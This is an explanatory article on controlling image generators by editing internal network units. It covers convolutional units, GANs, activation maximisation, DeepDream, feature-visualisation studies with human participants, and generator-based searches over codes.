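# Editing internal units to control image generators, from DeepDream to GAN dissection

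## Image networks, their units and three places to intervene

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups tried to control such pictures from inside the network. They looked for internal parts that represent something visible, such as a tree or a door, and turned those parts up, off or on. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, exaggerates whatever a network responds to in a picture. GAN dissection finds the parts of a generator that draw a given object. Model rewriting, which came later, changes the generator itself by rewriting the numbers that connect its parts.

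The idea was attractive because the units that match trees and doors had formed without anyone designing them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found units that match trees both in a network trained to label scenes and in networks trained to generate them, although the training data had no labels for trees. A user might be able to operate such units like the controls of a machine, but the evidence that they behave this way is mixed.

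### Layers, units and feature maps

These networks represent a picture as a grid of numbers and do most of their computation in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer has a set of small grids of weights, called filters. It slides each filter across the incoming grid and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products.

For example, a grey picture four pixels wide and four high is black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right, so every row is 0, 0, 1, 1. A two-by-two filter has −1 and +1 in both of its rows. Its sum is 0 over the black area, −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 across the boundary, and −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 over the white area. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so it produces a three-by-three grid in which every row is 0, 2, 0. That grid is the filter's feature map, and its numbers are activations. This filter responds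 to a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. On the mirror image, the sum at the boundary would be −2. Many networks replace negative values with 0 before the next layer, so in those networks the filter would contribute nothing.

A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters and produces one feature map, or channel, for each. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, call each channel a unit. Throughout the work on editing, the word means one filter together with the grid of activations it produces for each image. A filter in a deeper layer spans all the channels of the layer below, so it can combine an edge with a patch of green. The number of weights grows quickly. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, give the example of a layer that takes in 512 channels and puts out 256 through three-by-three filters. Each unit has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608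 weights, and the whole layer has about 1.2 million.

Units in different layers match different kinds of things. The 2020 study of individual units examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Its early layers work at the picture's full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, while the last ones use a 14 by 14 grid in which each position summarises a large patch of the picture. By a fairly lenient criterion of overlap, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, more than in any other layer. Matches to parts of objects peaked two layers earlier. One unit in the last layer responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only related scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar", not airplanes themselves. A threshold on this unit's peak activation identified airplanes in an unrelated collection of photographs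 with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Classifiers and generators

VGG-16 is a classifier, which takes a picture and outputs a label, while a generator outputs a picture. The generator that Bau and colleagues examined in the same study starts from a latent vector, a list of 512 random numbers, and passes it through 15 convolutional layers. The first layers work on grids of 4 by 4 positions. The grids then double in width and height in stages, until the last layer outputs the red, green and blue values of a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The training photographs determine the kind of scene the generator produces, such as kitchens or churches, and a different latent vector gives a different scene of that kind.

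Although a generator resembles a classifier in reverse, its object units are mostly in the middle layers rather than next to the random numbers it starts from. A classifier has them at the end, next to the label. In the Progressive GANs of the 2018 dissection study, Bau and colleagues found almost no units in the first layer that matched an object, except two that tended to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. This is why most attempts to add or remove an object work on the middle layers, where the grids are still coarse. In an 8 by 8 grid, each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture.

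A more important difference is that a generator's units help produce the picture, whereas a classifier's units respond to one that already exists. Switching off a tree unit in a classifier can change the label but not the picture. When Bau and colleagues switched off four VGG-16 units that match snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Switching off a tree unit in a generator may change the picture itself, because the unit's activations are part of the computation that draws the tree.

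Editing a unit may also change nothing. A unit for grass, for example, might be active wherever trees are about to appear without causing them. A unit that comes earlier in the computation than the trees could be their cause, but only an experiment that forces the unit off or on can show whether it is.

Most of the experiments used one family of generators. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a latent vector z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D receives a picture x and puts out D(x), the probability that x is a real one from the training set. Both networks work on the same quantity,

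V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E is an average, over real pictures in the first term and over random latent vectors in the second. Training adjusts D to make V large, which means high probabilities for real pictures and low ones for generated pictures, and adjusts G to make V small. In theory, with unlimited capacity, the contest ends when generated pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than answer ½ every time. In practice the training is notoriously unstable. Nobody tells G what a tree is at any point; the only signal it gets is how to change its pictures so that D takes them for real.

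Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2 come up repeatedly. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced Progressive GAN, which starts training on pictures of 4 by 4 pixels and gradually adds layers for finer detail. After training, its developers discard the discriminator and keep the generator. In the original StyleGAN, a small extra network converts the latent vector into a second vector, which sets a scale and an offset for every channel (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*). StyleGAN2 changed that step to remove blemishes that looked like drops of water. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) also reports that the new generator was much easier to invert. Inverting a generator means finding a latent vector that reproduces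 a given picture, which matters to anyone who wants to edit photographs and not only invented scenes.

Diffusion models are now the dominant framework for high-quality image generation, according to *Cross-Space Distillation* (2026). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as "no longer the frontier paradigm", though still useful where speed or fine control through the latent vector matters most. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps, which usually takes tens to hundreds of runs of the network for one picture, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026). A unit in a diffusion model therefore has a feature map for every step, while a unit in a GAN has one for the whole picture. Many newer diffusion models have also replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which processes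 the picture as a sequence of patches and has no exact counterpart to a convolutional channel. The GAN results are best read as history, with these two differences in mind.

### Three places to intervene

An editor can change the picture, the activations or the weights. The toy filter above shows how much the choice matters.

One way to intervene is to change the picture and leave the network as it is. Suppose every pixel starts at a grey of 0.5, so the filter's sum is 0 everywhere. Raising the two pixels under the +1 weights to 0.6 and lowering the two under the −1 weights to 0.4 at one position makes the sum there 0.4. Repeating this makes an edge appear in the picture, because the filter responds to edges. For a unit many layers deep, nobody can work out the right changes from the weights by inspection, but the network's gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the unit's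 activation. DeepDream uses this method. It needs only a classifier, not a generator, and produces one altered picture.

An editor can change the activations partway through a run. Bau and colleagues split the generator at a chosen layer. The early layers compute r = h(z), the stack of feature maps at that point, and the remaining layers turn it into the picture, x = f(r). The editor overwrites some of the numbers in r before the remaining layers process it. Setting a unit to zero is called ablation. In the toy example, it would turn the row 0, 2, 0 into 0, 0, 0, so later layers would receive no sign of an edge. Setting a unit to a high constant is called insertion. Either can apply to the whole feature map or only to chosen positions, so the editor can control where the picture changes as well as what changes. The latent vector doesn't offer this control over location, because its 512 numbers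 aren't tied to positions in the picture. The change lasts for a single run, and running the same latent vector again without the overwriting produces the original picture.

Changing the weights alters the network itself, so the edit affects every later picture. Swapping the −1 and the +1 in the toy filter, for example, makes it respond to the opposite kind of edge. Bau and colleagues edited the weights of a StyleGAN2 model that generates churches, and it then produced treetops growing out of towers in scene after scene, with no further action by the user. This is useful when the change is meant to last, but any unintended effects will last too, so such edits need care.

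### Four tests of an edit

A good edit does what the user asked, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, looks realistic, and works on pictures other than those used to prepare it. Researchers can rarely check all four by eye across thousands of images, so they rely on other networks to measure them.

To check whether an edit has removed trees, researchers use a separate segmentation network, which labels each pixel by the class of object it belongs to, and count the tree pixels before and after the edit. The network used in the dissection studies covers more than 300 classes. Bau and colleagues report that its average score on objects is only 23.4%, where the score is the overlap between the marked region and the true one, divided by their combined area. That average includes many rare objects, and the network probably does better on trees and buildings, but any figure for "trees removed"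 reflects both the edit's effect and the segmentation network's mistakes.

Researchers usually measure unwanted changes outside the edited region with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in a trained network. It therefore tracks how different the pictures look better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison would, and a lower score means they are more alike. The test is easy to set up with a generator, because the same latent vector produces the picture with and without the edit. The researcher masks the region that was supposed to change and computes LPIPS on the rest.

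Realism is harder to measure. One can show people pairs of pictures and ask which looks more real, or use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the statistical distance between the features of a set of generated pictures and those of real ones. Lower is better, and the best GAN in the comparison by Tselepi and colleagues scores 2.32 on a standard collection of photographs. FID can't be used to assess a single picture. It is also unsuitable for some edits. Churches with trees growing from their towers should differ from real churches, but that difference would worsen their FID. The last test, on new pictures, needs only a fresh batch of latent vectors.

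An experiment with faces shows why one test of an edit is not enough. Bau and colleagues edited a StyleGAN2 face generator to produce more smiles and measured the outcome on 10,000 generated faces. Their method, which makes a narrow change to one layer, raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 84.4%. Retraining all the weights towards the same goal did slightly better on this measure, at 85.8%, but it changed the rest of the picture much more. Outside the mouth region, the retrained model's pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.40 from the originals, against 0.04 for the narrow change. People who compared faces from the two methods found the retrained model's face more realistic in only 8.7% of pairs.

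## Amplifying a unit by changing the picture: Yosinski's method and DeepDream

An editor can amplify a deep unit by changing the picture along the gradient of the unit's activation. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which measures how fast the activation changes when that value increases slightly. Programs for training networks already compute gradients by working backwards through the layers, and a single backward pass gives the numbers for every pixel.

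The user picks a unit and a starting picture, which may be random noise. The program runs the picture through the network, computes the gradient of the unit's activation, moves every pixel a small step along it, cleans up the result and repeats the process with the new picture. Because a unit has a grid of activations, the user also has to choose which number to raise. Raising the average over the grid lets the pattern the unit responds to appear anywhere in the picture, while raising the value at one position limits it to the patch that position covers. Most of the research went into the clean-up step.

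### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it activation maximisation. They were looking for the picture

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the picture x, and "arg max" means the x that makes it largest. ‖x‖ is the picture's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Fixing the length at ρ matters because multiplying every pixel by ten could otherwise raise the activation without changing what the picture shows. The activation of a first-layer unit, before any further processing, is just a weighted sum of pixels, so the best picture for it is its own filter scaled to length ρ. Deeper units have no such shortcut, and for them Erhan and colleagues followed the gradient.

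They could have searched the training pictures for the ones that excite a unit most. But they argued that someone would then have to decide how many pictures to keep, what those pictures have in common, and which part of each one matters.

The first tests used small networks that learn without labels. Some learned from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others from 12 by 12 patches of natural pictures. Each run began with random pixel values, and after every step the program rescaled those values so that their vector length matched the average for training pictures. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised the researchers, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. They also tested each finished pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit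 it was made for.

With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different runs for the same unit no longer produced the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple, and they doubted that a deep unit in a network for large pictures would have a single pattern.

### Yosinski's four corrections

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used much larger pictures. The network was a classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Its input is a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. On networks of this kind, following the gradient alone produces very high activations but hardly ever a recognisable object. The resulting pictures contain extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns,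 and copies of a motif with no overall structure.

To counter this, the program applies a correction r after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here ∂a/∂x is the gradient, η (eta) is the step size, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old picture. The correction, also called a regulariser, makes the picture slightly more natural but usually lowers the activation somewhat.

A two-pixel picture can illustrate one step. Suppose the unit's activation is a = 3x₁ + x₂ and both pixels start at 1, so a = 4. The gradient is (3, 1) for any pixel values. With η = 0.1, the step moves the picture to (1.3, 1.1), and a rises to 5. If r then shrinks every pixel by a tenth, the picture becomes (1.17, 0.99) and a = 3 × 1.17 + 0.99 = 4.5, so the shrinking cancels half of the gain. The second pixel ends up darker than it started, even though brightening it would raise the activation, because its gradient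 is too small to offset the shrinking.

The next round gives (1.323, 0.981) and an activation of 4.95. Eventually the picture settles at (2.7, 0.9) with an activation of 9, where each step adds as much as the shrinking removes. The two pixels are then in the ratio 3 to 1, like the weights, so the finished picture is a scaled copy of the filter. Without the shrinking, the activation would rise by 1 every round indefinitely. In a deep unit, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the program has to recompute it each round, and different starting pictures may lead to different results.

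Yosinski and colleagues combined four corrections, each aimed at a recurring fault. They measured pixel values relative to the average of the ImageNet photographs, so zero is a neutral colour, not black.

- Decay multiplies every value by a number slightly below 1, as in the example. It stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture.
- Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine repeating patterns. It is slow, so the program blurs only every few steps.
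- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero. Nearly every pixel can add a little to the activation, so without clipping some pattern creeps into every corner of the picture.
- Clipping by contribution deals with the same fault, but removes the pixels that matter least to the activation, whether or not they are faint.

Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would require setting that pixel to zero and running the network again, once for each of more than 50,000 pixels. The program instead approximates the contribution by multiplying each value by its gradient, adding the results for the three colours and ignoring the sign of the total. In the two-pixel picture after one step, the contributions are 3 × 1.17 = 3.51 and 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, so the program would set the second pixel to zero first.

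Any of these corrections can spoil the picture. Very strong decay makes the optimisation fail, and heavy clipping leaves too little to recognise. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the results. They made most of their published pictures with a combination that has almost no decay (0.0001), a slight blur every fourth step and no clipping. Another of the four sets the 90% of pixels that contribute least to zero, which leaves sparse outlines. They report that a person can nearly always guess a unit's class from a set of such pictures. This is weak evidence, though, because they chose the settings that produced recognisable pictures and then selected the examples by hand.

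They also offered a tentative explanation for the fine patterns. In the first layer, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90 on ordinary photographs, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. The second layer's weights for fine edges therefore probably have to be larger for those edges to have an effect. The gradient passes backwards through the same weights, so it is too strong for fine detail. A later explanation is that many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to make the grid coarser, and going backwards through such a layer gives some pixels more gradient than others, in a checkerboard pattern. Both explanations could be true, but neither is settled.

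Pictures that look natural may still not show everything a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays every unit's feature map while a picture or live video runs through the network. They used it to examine conv5_2, unit number 2 in the fifth convolutional layer. The nine training photographs that activated the unit most strongly suggested that it detected dog faces, but in a different photograph it also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine photographs contained flowers, and the pictures made by activation maximisation showed them only partly. Amplifying conv5_2 to get a dog may therefore produce some petals as well. Units that respond to several unrelated things turned out to be common.

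### DeepDream

On 18 June 2015, three Google engineers published a variant that became far better known. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from a photograph instead of noise, and raised whatever a whole layer was already responding to instead of one chosen unit. Google then released the code in a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, so anyone could run it on their own photographs. (Caffe is a software library for neural networks.)

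The notebook's objective is the length of the layer's list of activations, its L2 norm. In practice the program uses half the sum of the squares, which is largest for the same pictures and has a simpler gradient:

L = ½ Σ aᵢ², so ∂L/∂x = Σ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x.

The sum includes every activation in the layer, at every position. Each activation pulls the picture towards whatever excites it, with a strength proportional to its current value. Suppose that, over one patch of cloud, a bird unit has an activation of 0.5 and a tower unit has 0.1. The pull towards a bird is then five times as strong. If a few steps raise the bird unit to 1.0 while the tower unit stays at 0.1, the pull becomes ten times as strong. A unit at 0 has no pull. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this feedback loop, in which a cloud that looks a little like a bird becomes more and more like one until a detailed bird appears.

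The default network is GoogLeNet, a classifier also trained on ImageNet. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, its training photographs were mostly of animals, which is why animals appear in the clouds. The training photographs limit what can appear, and the starting photograph influences what appears where. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. Some results were mixtures, with captions such as "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish".

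The choice of layer determines how complex the additions are. Lower layers respond to edges and their orientation, so amplifying them covers the photograph with strokes and simple ornaments. Amplifying higher layers adds eyes, faces and sometimes whole animals. The notebook uses a middle layer by default, and its second example uses an earlier one, which gives the sky an impressionist texture.

Three further tricks in the notebook keep the result from dissolving into noise:

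- Jitter shifts the picture by up to 32 pixels in each direction before every step, at random, and shifts it back afterwards. A fine pattern that excites the network only at one exact alignment then gains little from step to step.
- The program divides the gradient by its own average size and multiplies it by 1.5. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each step therefore changes a colour value by 1.5 on average, however strong or weak the gradient was.
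- The program works at four sizes, which the notebook calls octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before.

The notebook's example photograph of a sky is 1,024 by 575 pixels, so the smallest version is about 373 by 210. The program takes ten steps on that version, subtracts the unaltered small photograph to isolate the added detail, enlarges the detail and adds it to the next version up. It takes ten more steps there and repeats the process up to the full-size photograph, for 40 steps in all. A unit always covers a patch of the same size in pixels, which takes up much more of the scene in the smallest version. The early steps therefore draw large shapes, and the later ones fill them with smaller detail.

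A user can also zoom in on the output and feed it back into the program. The notebook does this a hundred times, cropping 5% of the picture each time. After a while the result no longer depends on the original photograph, and the process can start from random noise instead. Some patterns come up much more often than others.

The notebook gives the user more control over the content through an optional second picture, the guide. The program runs the guide through the network and stores its activations. For every position in the photograph, it finds the position in the guide whose activations match best, as measured by the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding activations). It then changes the photograph to strengthen that match. If the guide shows flowers, flower-like motifs spread over the sky. The user chooses the kind of motif but not where each one appears, which depends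 on the matching.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also generated pictures of single classes from noise, constraining neighbouring pixels to have similar values. Their pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Activation maximisation will draw an arm if doing so raises the activation. None of the corrections described so far could remove the arms, because they suppress patterns that don't occur in photographs, and arms do occur next to dumbbells.

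### Better pictures and mixed units

Two of the three engineers, Olah and Mordvintsev, continued the work with Ludwig Schubert. Their paper *Feature Visualization* (2017) arranges the corrections on a scale. At one end there is no correction, and the picture produces high activations but shows no visible object, like a kind of optical illusion for networks. At the other end the program only searches through real photographs, which always look natural but may contain things unrelated to the unit. The methods in between trade one fault for the other. For instance, blurring removes noise but also weakens real edges. A learned model of what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear what came from the unit and what from the model.

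Before each step, their own recipe randomly shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. Patterns can build up only if they still excite the unit after these changes.

They also had the program adjust the strengths of waves instead of pixel values. The waves range from ones that span the whole picture to very fine ones, and they are scaled so that no size has an advantage. The program treats colours in a similar way, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. These changes don't affect which picture has the highest activation, but they change the program's route and so which of many good pictures it reaches. With 2,560 steps for each picture, the results look far cleaner than Yosinski's.

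A clean picture can still give a false impression of a unit, because activation maximisation normally finds only one of the things that excite it. *Feature Visualization* therefore makes several pictures at once and rewards them for being different. For each picture, the program computes a table G, known as a Gram matrix, that records how strongly each pair of units in a layer responds at the same places:

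Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(position) · aⱼ(position),

with the sum over all positions. It then adds to the objective the term

C = −Σ (Gₚ · G_q) / (‖Gₚ‖ ‖G_q‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different pictures p and q. The fraction is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and smaller when they differ, so C goes up as the pictures become less alike. Since G doesn't record where in the picture anything happens, moving a motif to another corner earns nothing.

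This term completely changed the interpretation of one unit in GoogLeNet. The ordinary picture showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Among the varied pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond to fur. Photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. For another unit, the varied pictures showed several types of ball, which is still a single concept. A third unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A drawback of forcing the pictures to differ is that this can add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes.

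Because one unit responded to both cats and cars, Olah and colleagues doubted that single units are the right things to look at. They suggested thinking of a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Amplifying one unit means moving along its axis. The same program can just as easily amplify a mixture, such as 0.6 of one unit and 0.8 of another, by moving in a direction between their axes. When they added a unit for black-and-white pictures to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

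Early studies disagreed about whether single units are more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and others found in 2013 that they seemed equally meaningful, while Bau, Zhou and others found in 2017 that single units were meaningful more often. *Feature Visualization* takes a middle position, that many random directions seem to stand for something, though a smaller share of them than of single units. But its examples of random directions were hand-picked, and it gives no count. It also says that nobody had much idea how to find the useful directions, which limited what an editor could do with them at the time.

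### Tests with people

Someone choosing which units to edit by looking at such pictures needs the pictures to be informative. For years, the only evidence that they were informative was that they looked convincing. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how informative they are to people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

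Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excites a certain unit and one that hardly excites it, and had to pick the first. Some trials also showed them pictures made by the 2017 method, nine that excite the unit and nine that do the opposite. Other trials showed real photographs from the two extremes, and some gave no help. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with the synthetic pictures and 92% with the photographs. Without help, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly.

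The synthetic pictures carry information, but a simple search through a collection of photographs gives more. A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap under the same conditions, 72% for synthetic pictures against 91% for photographs. Experts on these networks did no better than other people. Results were much the same for random units and for units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret, which removes the common suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

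Real photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the pictures to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation of a unit should explain what it does with real photographs, which is reasonable for their purpose. But an editor might care more about what happens when the unit goes far above its normal range, and they didn't test that. They also used only photographs from the two extremes, which made the task as easy as possible, so the 82% is probably closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

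Another argument for synthetic pictures, and a main one in *Feature Visualization*, is that activation maximisation should draw only what excites a unit. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two the unit responds to. If the argument is right, synthetic pictures should help people predict how the unit will respond when part of a photograph is removed.

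Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a plain colour, placing it where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the study's authors. Each online participant saw only one kind of help.

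With synthetic pictures, the online participants were right 67% of the time. With real photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the important patch, they scored 66 to 67%. With no help they scored 60%. The difference between any help and none was statistically significant, but the differences among the kinds of help were not. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible, without considering the unit, scores 63%. The two authors did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

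A large square is imprecise because it may cover several features at once. Some units were also much easier than others, particularly when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Even so, the special advantage that people had claimed for synthetic pictures didn't appear in the one test designed to find it.

### Whether the pictures can mislead

The experiments with people don't settle whether the pictures accurately represent the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, began with an extreme case. They altered networks so that activation maximisation produced pictures they had chosen, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points in one network and didn't change in another. Such tampering requires full access to the network, and the researchers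 consider it unlikely in most settings, but it shows that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues' check on ordinary, unaltered networks matters more for editing. If a unit responds to cats, two photographs of cats should excite many of the same units in the layers before it, because both show paws and fur. A photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane should have fewer in common. If the synthetic cat picture shows what the unit responds to in photographs, it should excite roughly the same earlier units as real cats do. The researchers compared these similarities layer by layer and found that synthetic pictures excite the final unit largely through different units. They also observed that synthetic pictures usually drive units to much higher activations than photographs do.

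Geirhos and colleagues also proved mathematically that activation maximisation can be guaranteed to describe a unit correctly only if one already knows a great deal about the network. They still call the pictures useful, and they hope for networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable.

Zimmermann, Geirhos and Wieland Brendel worked on all three studies, and the experiments mainly concern GoogLeNet and the 2017 recipe, so the studies are not fully independent. Their findings still fit what others saw earlier in the flowers of conv5_2 and the unit for cats and cars.

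The result of amplifying a unit depends on the starting image. Starting from noise gives exactly the picture that the method makes, so the picture accurately shows what amplification does in that case. A photograph, as in DeepDream, may give a different result, because the unit may respond to other features in it and the steps may strengthen those instead.

### How much control this gave

A DeepDream user can choose the photograph, the layer, the number of steps and, optionally, a guide picture. These choices determine the general kind of features added, such as strokes, fur or buildings, and how strong they are. Choosing a single unit narrows the range further. Yosinski and colleagues generated pictures of whole classes, including beetles with connected structure over more than 100 pixels, so the method can produce more than texture. But the beetles have no scene around them, and the user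 cannot control their pose or size.

Controlling where a change appears is easier than controlling what appears there. A program can raise a unit's activation at only one place, or set the gradient to zero outside a region the user marks, and the rest of the photograph stays as it was. But to put a door in a wall, the program would have to draw a door of the right size, in the right perspective, with light from the right side. A door unit's activation may rise just as much for three overlapping door frames or a patch of panelling, and the loop stops at whichever it reaches first. The four corrections contain no information about walls or perspective, and neither do jitter and blurring.

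The edit has to be redone for every photograph, and the same settings that put a bird in one cloud may put a dog in the next. In practice, amplifying a unit lets a user control a texture or motif, but not which object appears where. Yosinski and colleagues thought the constraints on the picture had been too weak, and expected much better results from a learned model of natural pictures.

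## Amplifying a unit through an image generator

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy, Yosinski and colleagues (2016) used a generator as the learned model that Yosinski had hoped for a year earlier. They adjusted the numbers fed into the generator, rather than the pixels, to find pictures that strongly activated a unit in a classifier. A generator trained on photographs mostly produces images that look like photographs, so the search avoids most of the noise patterns that spoil a search over pixels. The method leaves the generator's own units unchanged.

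### Searching over codes instead of pixels

Two of the researchers, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had already trained the generator. They started from CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. Its sixth layer has no grid of positions and summarises the whole photograph in 4,096 numbers, called the code. They trained the generator to turn a code back into the photograph it came from, rewarding it for matching the photograph's pixels, matching the activations in an earlier layer of CaffeNet, and fooling a discriminator, as in a GAN. The code therefore describes a picture, unlike a GAN's latent vector, which is drawn at random.

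If G(y) is the picture for code y, and a(x) is the unit's activation for picture x, the program looks for

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖].

The second term slightly penalizes large codes, with λ = 0.005. To improve the code y, the program runs it through the generator, runs the resulting picture through the classifier, and then backpropagates through both networks. Backpropagating from the unit to the pixels gives the same gradient as a search over pixels. Continuing from the pixels to the code converts that gradient into a change for each of the code's 4,096 numbers. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

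Suppose a generator turns a one-number code, y, into the picture (y, 2y), which is fed to the two-pixel unit from earlier, a = 3x₁ + x₂. Raising y slightly raises a by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 times as much. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, y goes from 1 to 1.5 and the picture from (1, 2) to (1.5, 3). The same step taken directly on the pixels would give (1.3, 2.1), which this generator can't draw.

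The code needs limits as well. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each number in the code varies across real photographs and clipped that number to between zero and three standard deviations. The lower limit is zero because the layer never outputs negative values. Clipping substantially improved the pictures. They chose the remaining settings by trying random combinations and keeping the ones that gave the best pictures, again judging by eye.

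They also compared generators trained on codes from different layers. Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth and seventh layers produced whole objects. A likely reason is that each number in a convolutional code covers only a small patch, while the sixth layer's numbers depend on the whole picture. A convolutional code may therefore not determine whether the picture contains one robin or four.

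### Results for output and hidden units

Most of the published pictures are for output units. Each output unit is a single number, the classifier's score for one class, rather than a channel. Many of the pictures show one complete object in natural colours, such as a table lamp. The researchers also printed 120 randomly chosen examples, a fairer sample than a hand-picked one, and some of these are much worse. Dogs, for instance, often came out as blobs of fur. A generator also can't remove context that raises the activation, so the picture for "lawn mower" includes grass, much as the DeepDream dumbbells came with arms.

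The same generator worked well for a scene classifier with 205 categories and nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet. It did worse on GoogLeNet and worse still on ResNet, a much deeper network. The experiments don't show whether this is because the generator suits networks like the one it learned from or because the gradient deteriorates through so many layers.

Amplifying hidden units also produced reasonable pictures. People had already labelled units in the scene classifier by looking at the regions of real photographs that activated them, and the generated pictures generally agreed with those labels. For a unit labelled as a TV screen detector, the pictures also showed people on television. Faces of people and animals came out poorly.

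A user can combine units, though the outcome is hard to predict. When the researchers added two units' activations together, the unit that was easier to activate often dominated, so they also penalized the difference between the two activations. Pairing "brambling", a bird, with "dining table" produced a bird sitting on a table, and pairing it with "goldfish" produced a red bird.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

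The pictures for any one unit were too similar. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run produced a close-up of the flower against green, although the training photographs vary much more. The pictures resembled the nine photographs that activate the unit most, and new random starting points hardly increased the variety. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) replaced the search for one best code with a walk through many good ones.

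They began from probabilities. For a code h and a class c,

log p(h | c) = log p(h) + log p(c | h) + constant.

The first term on the right is high for codes that are typical of photographs, and the second is high for codes whose pictures the classifier assigns to c. Following the gradient of both and adding noise gives the update

h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | h)/∂h + noise of size ε₃.

The prior term, weighted by ε₁, pulls the code towards typical ones. R is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise added to codes. Subtracting the current code from R's output gives a direction towards more typical codes. For small amounts of noise, this difference is approximately proportional to the gradient of log p(h). In the version that worked best, R generates the image for h and passes it through the first six layers of CaffeNet to get a code back.

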